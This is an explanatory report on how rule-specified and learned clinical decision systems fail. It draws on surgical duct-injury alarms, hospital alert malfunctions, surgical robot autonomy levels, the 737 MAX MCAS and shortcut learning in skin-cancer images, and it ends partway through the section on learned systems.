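# How learned and rule-specified decision systems fail in surgery and other high-stakes work, and how far to trust them

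## Rule-specified and learned systems, and the operation used as an example

A clinical decision system is software that takes in facts about a patient and returns a warning, a recommendation or, if it controls an instrument, a movement. A rule-specified system makes decisions using conditions and actions that people wrote down, while a learned system uses parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a statistical model, which a computer has fitted to examples. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, call the two kinds knowledge-based and non-knowledge-based, and trace computerised decision support in general to the 1970s.

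*Two Sides of the AI/ML Coin in Health Care*, an undated post from the US government's health IT office, gives a typical written rule that women aged 45 to 54 with an average risk of breast cancer should have a mammogram every year. A learned model would instead use thousands of past patients' records, including who developed cancer, to estimate a new patient's probability of cancer. Written rules like this one express how experts think care should go. Learned models can address the many questions for which no guideline exists, because they are built from what happened in past cases.

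Both kinds of system go wrong. A failure mode is one distinct way of going wrong, with its trigger, its effect and any signs by which someone can detect it. A mistaken mammogram reminder may lead to a wasted visit, but a mistake in an operating theatre can leave a patient needing repairs for years. Gallbladder removal, one of the most common operations in the world, carries this risk.

### The duct that must stay whole

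The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile, a digestive fluid. The liver makes bile and drains it through the common hepatic duct. A side branch, the cystic duct, connects the gallbladder to this duct. Below the junction, the main duct is called the common bile duct and continues to the bowel. To remove the gallbladder (cholecystectomy), a surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder with blood. The surgeon must leave every other duct in the area intact.

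The tubes look alike, lie close together and start out buried in fat, which is often inflamed. A surgeon who takes the common bile duct for the cystic duct cuts the liver's main drain. Porter, Jorge and colleagues, in *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), put bile duct injury down largely to this sort of misread anatomy. The standard guard against it is the critical view of safety, a check that Strasberg and colleagues introduced under that name in 1995. Before cutting, the surgeon must have

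1. cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the gap between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the liver;
2. freed the lower third of the gallbladder from the cystic plate, the sheet of tissue that holds it to the liver;
3. identified two structures, and only two, entering the gallbladder.

If all three hold, the two structures are very probably the right ones to cut.

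Surgeons often skip the check or do it badly. Porter and colleagues cite a multicentre review in which surgeons documented the view in fewer than 60% of cases, and a study of 50 publicly posted videos of robotic operations in which surgeons achieved it in 4. The posted videos are not a random sample, so this 8% can't be taken as the rate for robotic operations in general. But learned systems train on footage of gallbladder surgery, and that footage can't be assumed to show the check done properly.

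Estimates of the injury rate vary with the definition of injury and the period studied. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review from April 2025, reports bile duct injuries of all types in 0.4% of planned laparoscopic (keyhole) operations and 0.8% of emergency ones, and major injuries in 0.1% and 0.3%. An analysis of 307,788 cases by Pucher and colleagues, cited in *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system*, found that the rate fell from 0.69% in 1994–1999 to 0.22% in 2010–2014. A fair working estimate is two to eight injuries per 1,000 operations, one to three of them major. According to *Management of multicausal iatrogenic bile duct injuries with biliary fistula*, surgeons in the United States remove about 750,000 gallbladders a year, more than 85% of them by keyhole surgery. Even at two injuries per 1,000 operations, well over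 a thousand patients would be injured each year.

The move to robots has not clearly helped. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, from March 2025, reports a bile duct injury rate of 0.72% with a robot and 0.23% with ordinary keyhole surgery. The ratio stayed close to three among low-, medium- and high-risk patients, which counts against the idea that the difference arises only because surgeons use the robot on harder cases. A surgeon at a console directs these robots' instruments, and the robots make no decisions. Porter and colleagues report a theory, which they call anecdotal, that the steady, magnified picture gives surgeons a false sense of security. They also note that more recent reports show lower rates.

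### One warning, built twice

Suppose a hospital wants a device that warns a surgeon who is about to cut a duct too early. The rule-specified version could have a single rule: if the clip applier or scissors approach a tubular structure and any of the three parts of the critical view is missing, sound an alarm and show which part.

Sutton and colleagues describe the parts of a system that runs such a rule: a base that holds the rules, an inference engine that fetches the patient's data and tests each condition against that data, and a channel for showing the result to the user. The logic is easy by comparison with defining the terms and getting the inputs. Someone has to decide what "cleared" means, including how much fat may remain, and the device needs a source for each fact. The simplest source is a nurse who asks the surgeon about each part and ticks three boxes during the pause that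 SAGES already recommends before clipping. However, Porter and colleagues point out that surgeons' own assessment of the view is not a reliable guide to whether they have achieved it, so the rule could run correctly on wrong inputs.

For the learned version, the builders collect video of several hundred operations and ask experienced surgeons to label frames, giving each of the three parts a 1 if the frame shows it and a 0 if not. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) lists one such dataset for the critical view, Endoscapes, along with models that mark safe and dangerous zones for dissection in gallbladder surgery.

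A neural network then turns the pixels of a frame into three scores between 0 and 1, through a long chain of simple calculations whose parameters start out arbitrary. A formula measures the error, or how far each score is from its label. A common choice is −ln *p* for a score *p* when the label is 1, and −ln(1 − *p*) when the label is 0. If the surgeons marked the triangle as cleared, a score of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.30. The computer shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the total error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. Nobody ever writes down what a cleared triangle looks like. The trained network reproduces the surgeons' labels on those frames, and its builders hope that it will do the same on new ones.

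Somebody still has to choose the score below which the alarm sounds, say 0.8. That threshold is a hand-written rule applied to the learned part's output.

Engineers have the same two options for a robot that moves the instruments itself. The part of its software that turns what it senses into its next movement is called its policy. Engineers can write a policy by hand or fit one by imitation learning. In imitation learning, they record what the cameras and joints registered at each instant and what the surgeon did next, then adjust the policy's parameters until its output is close to the surgeon's movement. Research groups have got as far as testing learned policies on pig gallbladders outside the body. Engineers don't have to label individual frames, because the surgeon's movement serves as the answer. But the policy inherits the habits in the recordings, so if most of those surgeons skipped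 the critical view, it learns to skip it too. The health IT office makes the same point about learned decision support in general, which learns from what is commonly done, and that may not be what is best.

### A case nobody foresaw

In Mirizzi syndrome, a gallstone lodged near the outlet of the gallbladder presses on the common hepatic duct. Inflammation can fuse the gallbladder to the duct, leaving no triangle to clear. The surgeon then cannot tell whether exactly two structures enter the gallbladder, so the third box stays empty. Whether the alarm sounds depends on a choice the rule's programmer made, perhaps without noticing. It sounds if an empty box counts as "missing", but not if the rule needs a filled box before it can run.

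Another patient's cystic artery divides early, so three structures enter the gallbladder. The arrangement is harmless and the surgeon can trace it. But a rule can only be applied literally, and this one requires two structures, so the alarm continues until someone switches it off.

The second possibility has occurred in hospitals. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert meant to get vaccinations to patients who had lost their spleen, and with it some of their protection against infection. The alert relied on the problem list, a summary section of the electronic record. Of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% had no such entry on that list. The alert never fired for them, and their doctors had no sign that anything was wrong, so this was a silent failure. The rule itself was sound, as far as the account shows. The remedy was a second piece of software to improve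 the list.

For the Mirizzi patient, the learned version still produces three scores, because its arithmetic works on any grid of pixels, whatever the camera shows. If the training footage included plenty of badly inflamed gallbladders, the scores may be good, and the model may well give a warning where the rule had no value to work on. But it may instead return 0.93 because the fused tissue happens to share some texture with a well-cleared triangle. The surgeon at the screen cannot tell which has happened. Builders can add a separate check for unfamiliar images, but that check can also make errors.

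Both versions miss some relevant facts. Suppose last week's scan report describes a duct from the right half of the liver that joins the others unusually low, where the surgeon will be cutting. The rule has no criterion for this, and the model receives only video. The duct is an example of a contextual signal, which is a fact about the patient or the situation that changes the right decision but lies outside the usual inputs or their usual meaning.

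### Who has first principles?

A surgeon who had read that report would reason from how bile flows. Each part of the liver needs a route to the bowel, so a tube that drains the liver must stay intact, whatever it looks like and however many other tubes lie beside it. A first-principles model is an explicit account of cause and effect, such as anatomy or physiology, that a person can use to work out a new case.

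Either kind of system, rule-specified or learned, may contain such a model or lack one. Surgeons once drew the conclusion "only two structures" from anatomy, and the software contains that conclusion but not the anatomy behind it. The mammogram rule contains nothing about how tumours grow. A programmer could instead give the software a map of the ducts that drain the liver and have it check each proposed cut against the map. The system would still be rule-specified, and it could cope with the low-joining duct if someone supplied this patient's map.

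Whether learned models represent causes is an open question, and the answer probably differs from one model to the next. Fitting favours any feature that predicts the label. Sometimes the best predictor is a causal one, so a network can come to represent, for instance, that a certain tube leads up into the liver, but fitting does not guarantee this. A high score on recorded video cannot show whether a network has learned the cause, because the cause and the features that usually accompany it appear together in recordings. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* describes causal AI (learning methods that model cause and effect explicitly) as a future aim that still needs new techniques.

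### Most products mix the two

The duct alarm combines learned scores with a hand-written threshold, and real products are usually mixtures too. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 studies of medical rule engines published between 2007 and 2023. It describes a gradual shift from plain database queries towards combinations with machine learning and recommends investment in such hybrids, although it reports that only one of the 28 studies used supervised learning (fitting to labelled examples) to predict outcomes. A SAGES white paper on AI regulation describes static surgical instruments giving way to devices with sensors and some automation, such as staplers that sense how far the tissue is compressed, and to hybrids of hardware and software that include AI. Another common mixture puts a fixed limit, a hand-written condition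 that blocks or stops an action, around a learned component.

So a committee has to ask, for each decision inside a product, whether people wrote that part or a computer fitted it. The answer may not be in the paperwork. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found two robots whose submissions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, reported machine learning. The manufacturers of three more advertised it on their websites, but the FDA summaries did not mention it.

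### Levels of autonomy, and where surgical products stand in 2026

How much damage a failure can do depends partly on how much the machine may do before a person steps in. A device that only advises, like the duct alarm, is at the low end. In *Medical robotics*, Yang et al. (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for robots, modeled on those for self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues used levels 1 to 5 of a similar scale to sort the 49 surgical robots they found among FDA clearances from 2015 to 2023.

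| Level | Division of labour | Robots in the count by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | level not used |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control; the robot steadies or guides | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot draws up a plan for this patient and carries it out; the surgeon approves and supervises | 3 |
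| 4, high autonomy | The robot runs a whole procedure with minimal intervention | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | No human takes part | 0 |

Different authors assign different levels to the same kind of robot. Yang et al. put surgeon-driven console robots at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at level 1. Lee and colleagues put robots that mill bone for a joint implant at level 3, while Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put them at level 4. Descriptions of what the robots do also differ. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of January 2026, repeats the finding that 6% of cleared robots reach level 3 but credits them with tasks such as suturing, whereas the three robots in question mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

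A 2017 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, summarised in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, splits autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A description in these terms does not depend on which autonomy scale a product's maker prefers. With the bone-milling robot, the software generates a plan, the surgeon selects it by approving it, the machine executes it and the surgeon monitors the result. The duct alarm does some of the monitoring and nothing else.

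A system can be highly autonomous without using machine learning. Gumbs and colleagues point out that lasers reshape the cornea, robots mill bone and radiosurgery machines deliver radiation without a person guiding the tool, and that this autonomy is "programmed rather than learned". They even treat pacemakers and implanted defibrillators as effectively level 5, since these sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved. Programming probably works in these operations partly because bone is rigid and the surgeon has fixed the eye in place, so a plan made beforehand stays valid, whereas a gallbladder stretches and bleeds, and its ducts are hidden in fat. Lee and colleagues found that the two robots with machine learning in their FDA submissions used it for modest jobs such as steering the camera and taking measurements.

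Their count stops in December 2023. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, published in May 2026, still describes surgical robots as "fundamentally human-in-the-loop", with limited autonomy for single tasks. The newest robot, Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, fits that description because the surgeon works it from a console. The FDA authorised it in July 2026 for a list of abdominal operations that includes gallbladder removal, according to NDTV Profit's *Johnson & Johnson Enters Robotic Surgery Market; Flagship Device Gets FDA Nod*. Full autonomy in the operating theatre is still a matter of debate, chiefly over whether a patient should prefer a machine surgeon with better results but unexplained decisions to a human one.

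Regulators are still working out what to require of more independent systems. In September 2026 the FDA issued 50 pages of draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices, covering matters such as delay, instrument control and training, and set a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices for 2–3 December (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). A month earlier it had suggested a scheme for devices built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Under that scheme, assessors would consider a device's autonomy together with the harm a wrong output could do (Mondaq, 2026, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*). If they applied the same test to the duct alarm, it could rank high even though it moves nothing, because a surgeon may take its silence as permission to cut.

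## How to find the failures of a rule-specified system

When a duct alarm fails to sound, the surgeon has no sign that it failed, and the same is true of any rule whose output is a warning. Most of the evidence on how written rules fail comes from hospital reminders and drug alerts. These are simpler than a surgical device, but hospitals log each time one fires, so researchers can look back and see when an alert stopped.

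### Four alerts at one hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where they had access to the source code, the logs and the people who had built the system. To estimate the size of each failure, they fitted a line to the number of times the alert fired each day when it was working normally, allowing for the date and for weekends. They then used the line to predict the number of alerts for the faulty period and compared that with the actual number.

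| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099 and nobody updated the rule | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missed |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, and left their values blank | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missed |
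| All reminders in the system | A software upgrade disturbed the code that processes reminders | A few days | 859,182 surplus alerts |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for coronary artery disease | After a server restart, a separate drug-classification service reported that no drug belonged to this class | 19 days | 69,592 surplus alerts |

The figures count alerts, and one patient can set off the same alert many times, so the number of patients affected was much smaller. The durations are more informative. Staff complained almost at once about surplus alerts, such as the reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy. Other alerts were missing for years. One of the researchers found the amiodarone fault by chance while showing the system to outsiders. The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts, and the gap in the lead-screening alert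 stood out.

To see whether other hospitals had the same trouble, the team surveyed chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Respondents could name several causes; 18 blamed a software upgrade and 18 blamed a change to codes or data fields. Twenty-four had learned of a malfunction from users' reports, but only nine from ongoing testing. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. Officers with a bad experience were probably more inclined to answer, so the survey can't be used to estimate how common malfunctions are in hospitals generally.

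*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) classifies a larger collection of 68 cases from 14 American sites. In 33 of them the rule fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. Another 14 rules showed the wrong text or offered the wrong action, and three slowed the record system down. Users reported 37 of the 68, and testing found five. The collection leaves out most errors that testers caught before a rule went live, which makes testing look worse than it is. Users also report false alarms much more readily than missing ones, so failures to fire are probably more common than 18 in 68.

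By April 2022, 28 published articles had described 130 malfunctions of rule-based clinical software. The newer cases added organisational policy, hardware errors and the source of the data to the 2018 list of causes. Only 29 of the 130 descriptions (22%) covered the possible effect on patients, so this literature can't show how often a broken rule injures anyone.

### A case the rules omit

A reviewer can start by looking for patients the rule's designers overlooked. In one of the 68 cases, a hospital wanted an alert for everyone receiving any form of heparin, a drug that prevents clots. The expert who specified the rule listed only the codes for ordinary heparin, so the alert never fired for patients on the low-molecular-weight form. Wright and colleagues class this as one of 11 conceptualisation errors, which are faults in the design itself.

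An omission seldom shows in the rule's own output. To find one, reviewers can compare the patients for whom the rule fired with those who should have triggered it according to another source. For heparin, that source could be the pharmacy's dispensing record. Someone found the splenectomy alert's omission, described earlier, this way, by searching the whole record for the word "splenectomy" instead of relying on the problem list. A device like the duct alarm has no firings to compare before it goes into use. Its builders can instead give surgeons a set of unusual cases, ask them to think aloud as they decide, and write down every fact they use that the rule has no field for.

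The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs with hundreds of rules taken from specialists, had this problem on a larger scale. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, used around 500 rules to choose antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. It did well in that field. In a 1979 study by Yu and colleagues, specialists rated treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had chosen them. They found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, and none of the five faculty specialists whose choices were also rated scored above 62.5%.

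In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the computer scientist John McCarthy considered a case just outside MYCIN's field. If someone entered into MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestine, he wrote, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before then, because cholera kills through loss of fluid. MYCIN had no rules for replacing fluid or for recognising that a case lay beyond its competence. Researchers call a system brittle when it performs like a specialist within the limits of its rules but fails abruptly outside them, with no change in how it presents its answers. McCarthy added that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, so the system's safety depended on its user's medical knowledge.

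Fixing these failures by adding rules is difficult because the rules have to come from experts, who often can't state what they know. A surgeon removing a gallbladder may see that the hepatocystic triangle is clear enough to proceed, but be unable to say what width of remaining fat would change that judgment. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of expert systems, called getting knowledge out of experts and into programs the field's bottleneck.

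Even when experts could state what they knew, the rules written from it often left out the reasons. William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, discussed a rule against giving young children tetracycline. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing teeth and bones and can stain the teeth permanently. A doctor who knows this may accept stained teeth to save a child's life when no other drug will work. MYCIN contained the prohibition without the reason, so it had no basis for making that exception.

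### A rule that is wrong or out of date

A rule designed to cover the right patients can also be built incorrectly in the software. This was the most common cause among the 68 cases, accounting for 14 of them. For example, an analyst setting up a chlamydia screening alert might enter a minimum age of 10 instead of 16. One hospital's pneumococcal vaccine reminder, intended for adults, fired only for children.

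When a rule is too broad, it triggers alerts for patients who plainly don't need them, and the best place to find these errors is in the reasons doctors enter when they dismiss an alert. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe a rule that called for blood-level checks in patients on cyclosporine. Transplant patients who swallow the drug need these checks, but people who use it as eye drops don't, because hardly any of it reaches the blood. One doctor dismissed the alert with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and comments like that led the hospital to correct the rule. Doctors stop leaving such comments once they have seen so many bad alerts that they no longer read them.

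Close monitoring can reveal more errors in a single rule than one might expect. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in one alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, mostly caused by errors in how the alert was designed or built. The research team checked patients' charts and reports of when the alert fired, which few hospitals do for an ordinary reminder.

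Counting how often something happens despite a rule meant to block it can reveal the rule's failures. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) describes a large Korean hospital that introduced software to stop orders above the maximum dose of high-risk drugs. Nine such orders still got through during the study. Staff re-examined the program, found and corrected an error, and saw no more excessive orders. They could find the error because they were counting these orders separately from the software's warnings.

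An outdated rule is harder to spot. If a medical society changes the age at which screening should begin, the software still runs as before, its daily counts stay level, and a doctor who learned the old guideline sees nothing odd. The only sign is a mismatch between the rule and the current guideline, so someone has to know which guideline the rule came from and keep checking whether that guideline has changed.

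In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) found three to four people managing thousands of rules at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, with no clinical owner for any of them. Staff record a rule's rationale when they approve it, but the record isn't linked to the rule afterwards. Some vendor-supplied rules were several versions behind. A reviewer at another hospital can ask for the name of each rule's owner, the guideline behind the rule and the date someone last checked the rule against that guideline. If the hospital can't produce these, it has no way of noticing that a rule is out of date.

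The hardest error to see is a rule that does exactly what its authors decided, when the decision was questionable. Since March 2018 the United Kingdom has ranked most adults waiting for a donor liver by a transplant benefit score. The score is a mixture in this report's terms, because statisticians fitted its weights to past patients' records, but people wrote down the quantity that it ranks by:

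benefit = expected survival over the next five years with the transplant − expected survival over the next five years without it

A 60-year-old who can expect to live 4.5 of the next five years with a transplant and one year without it has a benefit of 3.5 years. A 30-year-old who would survive three years without a transplant can score at most two, even if a new liver would give her another 40 years of life, because the formula counts only the first five years. The limit leaves out most of what a young patient stands to gain, though there is a reasonable case for it, since predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go.

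Attia and colleagues, in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), found that the scheme put younger adults at a disadvantage. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and colleagues had reported implausible scores for patients with liver cancer, which were lower than those of comparable patients without it. Neither result required a software fault. A reviewer can find effects like these before the scheme ranks any patients by entering the same imaginary patient many times and changing only the age or only the diagnosis. If the score moves in a direction that clinicians can't defend, the specification needs to be reviewed.

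### An input whose code or meaning has changed

Rules refer to drugs, tests and diagnoses by codes that other departments control. New codes and new kinds of value account for 16 of the 68 cases.

The amiodarone failure shows how slowly evidence of a failure can build up. When the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, patients already taking it kept the old code in their records, so the alert kept firing for them. Patients who started later had the new code, but the rule applied only after a year of treatment, so the failure had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the daily count of alerts fell gradually as the earlier patients stopped taking the drug. A monitor that looks for sudden drops would probably have missed this.

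A better sign of failure is a change in how often doctors use a rule's inputs, such as the drugs it names. One medical centre had an alert about blood-level tests for carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug sold under several brand names. An analyst reviewing prescriptions noticed a sudden dip in those for one of the brands named in the rule. Doctors had switched to a new brand, Equetro, which the pharmacy had added to the drug list but nobody had added to the rule.

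The opposite error occurred when a laboratory changed the code of its thyroid test from "TSH" to "TSH3", and an alert to order the test began appearing for patients who had just had it. Changing units from pounds to kilograms can cause errors in any rule that calculates with weight. A rule written for numeric potassium results may fail when the laboratory returns "specimen hemolyzed", meaning that the blood cells had burst and the sample was useless.

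A rule can start to fail without any change to its code, because the facts it relies on have changed. One organisation's alert reminded doctors to offer treatment to smokers unless they were already on a drug from a list that included varenicline, which was then a tablet for quitting smoking. In 2021 the US regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. Smokers who used the spray then counted as treated, so the alert stopped firing for them. Wright and colleagues found the failure because a team member saw an advertisement for the spray on Facebook and thought to check. They recommend automatically notifying the people who maintain the rules whenever a known drug appears in a new form.

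The most direct test is to create a fictitious patient in the live system and order the drug through the screen a doctor would use. Staff found the amiodarone failure in roughly this way, by accident, during a demonstration. A tester who typed code 40 straight into the rule would have missed the failure, because the rule still works for that code.

### Rules that interact

Rules that work correctly alone can still fail together. Hospitals save work by letting several rules share one list, such as the set of codes that define coronary artery disease. In one of the 68 cases, an engineer corrected this list for one rule and broke another that used it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* names other conflicts between rules, such as alerts with the same trigger or overlapping workflows.

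A general setting can cancel a particular rule. One organisation had switched off warnings about duplicate drugs when the two were given by different routes. That makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but it also meant doctors got no warning when they prescribed an injected anticoagulant to a patient already taking one by mouth, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

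A rule can also fail because the person who writes it misunderstands the database it uses. Prictor constructs a legal scenario from an American case report. A drug database puts medicines with both alpha-blocking and beta-blocking effects in a separate group. The engineer who writes the alert makes the easy mistake of assuming that these medicines are in the plain beta-blocker group too. After a heart attack, a patient who is already taking one of them triggers an alert to start a beta-blocker. The doctor prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose, a death Prictor invented for the legal argument.

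An interaction shows up as a change in one alert's behaviour on the day someone edits a different rule, a shared list or the underlying software. To catch it early, testers rerun the checks for every rule after any change, which is called regression testing. Brigham and Women's had no such process when someone added a smoking condition to the lead alert. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer meant to edit another rule. If so, the tests would have covered only that other rule.

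The hospital's 201 alerts make 20,100 pairs, and some conflicts need three rules, so there are too many combinations to check by hand. The most useful pairs to examine are those in which one rule can silence another. For example, the makers of the duct alarm might add a second rule that mutes warnings while the surgeon is dealing with bleeding, to avoid distraction. Few surgeons would object to that rule, but a surgeon is also likely to place a clip in a hurry during bleeding, and the second rule would mute the duct alarm at that moment.

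### A correct rule fed by a faulty sensor

The most damaging recent example is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose higher still. To counter this, Boeing added a rule to the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air rose above a threshold while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted part of the tail to bring the nose down. Two vanes measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

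In October 2018, the vane MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. In March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the left vane's reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right vane's was about 15. On both flights, the software followed its rule and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

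The rule's logic had not failed. The disagreement between the two vanes was the evidence of the fault, but the software did not compare their readings. The revised version keeps MCAS off if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees and lets it act only once for each high reading.

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might move the tail when it shouldn't, but its simulator tests did not reveal the danger. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that the tests had reproduced the unwanted movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. In a real aircraft, that fault also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to make sense of several alarms at once. A test for this kind of failure needs to corrupt the input itself and include everything else that depends on that input.

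Hospital software can also fail because a rule relies on a single source of information. In the aspirin case, the rule used a classification service to identify antiplatelet drugs. When the service wrongly identified none, the rule treated patients who were already taking aspirin as untreated. Another hospital sent its scan orders to an outside program that assessed whether they were appropriate. For four days, a connection fault kept the results from arriving. Nobody complained, but an automatic monitor caught the fault because the alert had gone from over 1,000 firings a day to none.

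The simplest version of the duct alarm depends on three boxes that a nurse ticks on the surgeon's word, and surgeons are poor judges of their own critical view. A second source would help, such as a colleague who answers the same three questions from a still image without hearing the surgeon's answers. A disagreement would be a reason to stop before cutting, even though it wouldn't show who was wrong. Fixed limits around a learned robot also depend on their inputs, because a limit on where an instrument may go is only as good as the measurement of where it is.

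### Are rules safer because people can read them?

Obvious errors can go unnoticed in rule-specified systems, even though people often defend these systems on the grounds that anyone can inspect them. The rule behind the lead alert was about two-year-olds but included a smoking condition. Any doctor who read it would have seen immediately that this was absurd, but it seems that nobody noticed for 850 days. The hospital group to which Brigham and Women's belongs was managing more than 7,000 rules in several authoring tools, according to *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* (2012). At five minutes a rule, reading them all once would take one person nearly 15 working weeks, and the review would miss an accidental edit made the next day.

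Reading the rules helps much more once someone suspects a fault. The staff at Brigham and Women's corrected the amiodarone rule the day after they noticed it was broken, because they could see the wrong code in it. This still depends on good records. For the lead alert, the database where engineers were supposed to record their changes had no entry and the automatic log was faulty, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained.

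The other supposed strength of written rules is that they can be tested exhaustively. The duct alarm's inputs are three boxes, each of which can be ticked, unticked or blank, and whether an instrument is near a duct. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, and a tester could run all of them in an afternoon. The test would show what the alarm does when a box is left blank, which decided whether it sounded for the patient with Mirizzi syndrome. Nobody can test a network on every possible video frame in the same way. Exhaustive testing also becomes impractical for larger rule systems. One with 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion combinations, and although a computer can run them all, nobody can specify the right answer for each.

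Software can look for logical errors within rules. In *Algorithmic Detection of Boolean Logic Errors in Clinical Decision Support Statements*, Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2021) collected 260,698 logic statements from nine health care organisations and used a program to rewrite each one in a simpler equivalent form. If a condition disappears in the rewriting, it had no effect on the result, and its author may have intended something else. The program simplified 44,890 statements, and the team found errors in 209 of them, fewer than one in a thousand of all the statements collected. Flawed logic of the kinds they looked for therefore seems to be rare. But the amiodarone rule would have passed this check, because looking for code 40 is not illogical.

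Inspection and testing check whether a rule matches its specification, so they can find a wrong age, a blank condition or a contradiction, but not an error in the specification itself. MCAS moved the tail when its reading was high, and the liver score counted five years of survival, both as specified. To find errors like these, people start from the harm and work backwards.

Thomas and colleagues used one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, on the Veterans Affairs rules. For every action a system can take, the analysts ask how harm could follow if the action is missing, happens when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon. For the duct alarm, asking about timing reveals a fault that all 54 tests could miss. The alarm might give the right answer every time but sound a second after the clip has closed. The method depends on the analysts' imagination. The report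 found no sign that the vendor had done any effective analysis of this kind, or that the government required one.

None of this evidence compares a written rule with a learned model on the same task, so it can't establish which is safer. It does support the narrower claim that a written rule is easier to diagnose and repair once someone knows it has failed. To get this benefit, hospitals need a way to notice failures. For missing alerts, tracking how many times an alert fires each day has a much better record than waiting for a complaint.

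## How to find the failures of a learned system

When staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital began to suspect a fault in their amiodarone alert, they could open the rule and see the wrong code. Investigators can't inspect a neural network this way, because it may have millions of parameters, and usually none of them corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise. Its typical faults come from its training examples, so investigators have to work out what in those examples predicted the answer, then test whether the model depends on it.

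### Why fitting rewards a shortcut

Training favours any feature that predicts the label, so a model can come to rely on traces of the camera or of one clinic's habits as well as on signs of the disease. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people use the system.

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink before they remove it. For illustration, suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs of moles, 200 of which show cancer, and that ink appears on 80% of the cancers and 10% of the benign moles.

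| | Cancer | Benign | Total | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 160 | 80 | 240 | 67% |
| No ink | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5% |
| All photographs | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

A model could ignore the moles and return 0.67 for every photograph with ink and 0.05 for every photograph without it. Under the error formula used for the duct alarm (−ln *p* for a cancer, −ln(1 − *p*) for a benign mole), its average error would be 0.31, compared with 0.50 for a model that returned 0.20 for every photograph. Using ink alone therefore reduces the error by almost two-fifths, so a model will learn to use it during fitting.

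Testing on held-back photographs from the same clinics doesn't expose the problem, because ink predicts cancer just as well in those photographs. If the model labels every inked mole as cancer and every other mole as benign, it is right in 880 of 1,000 cases.

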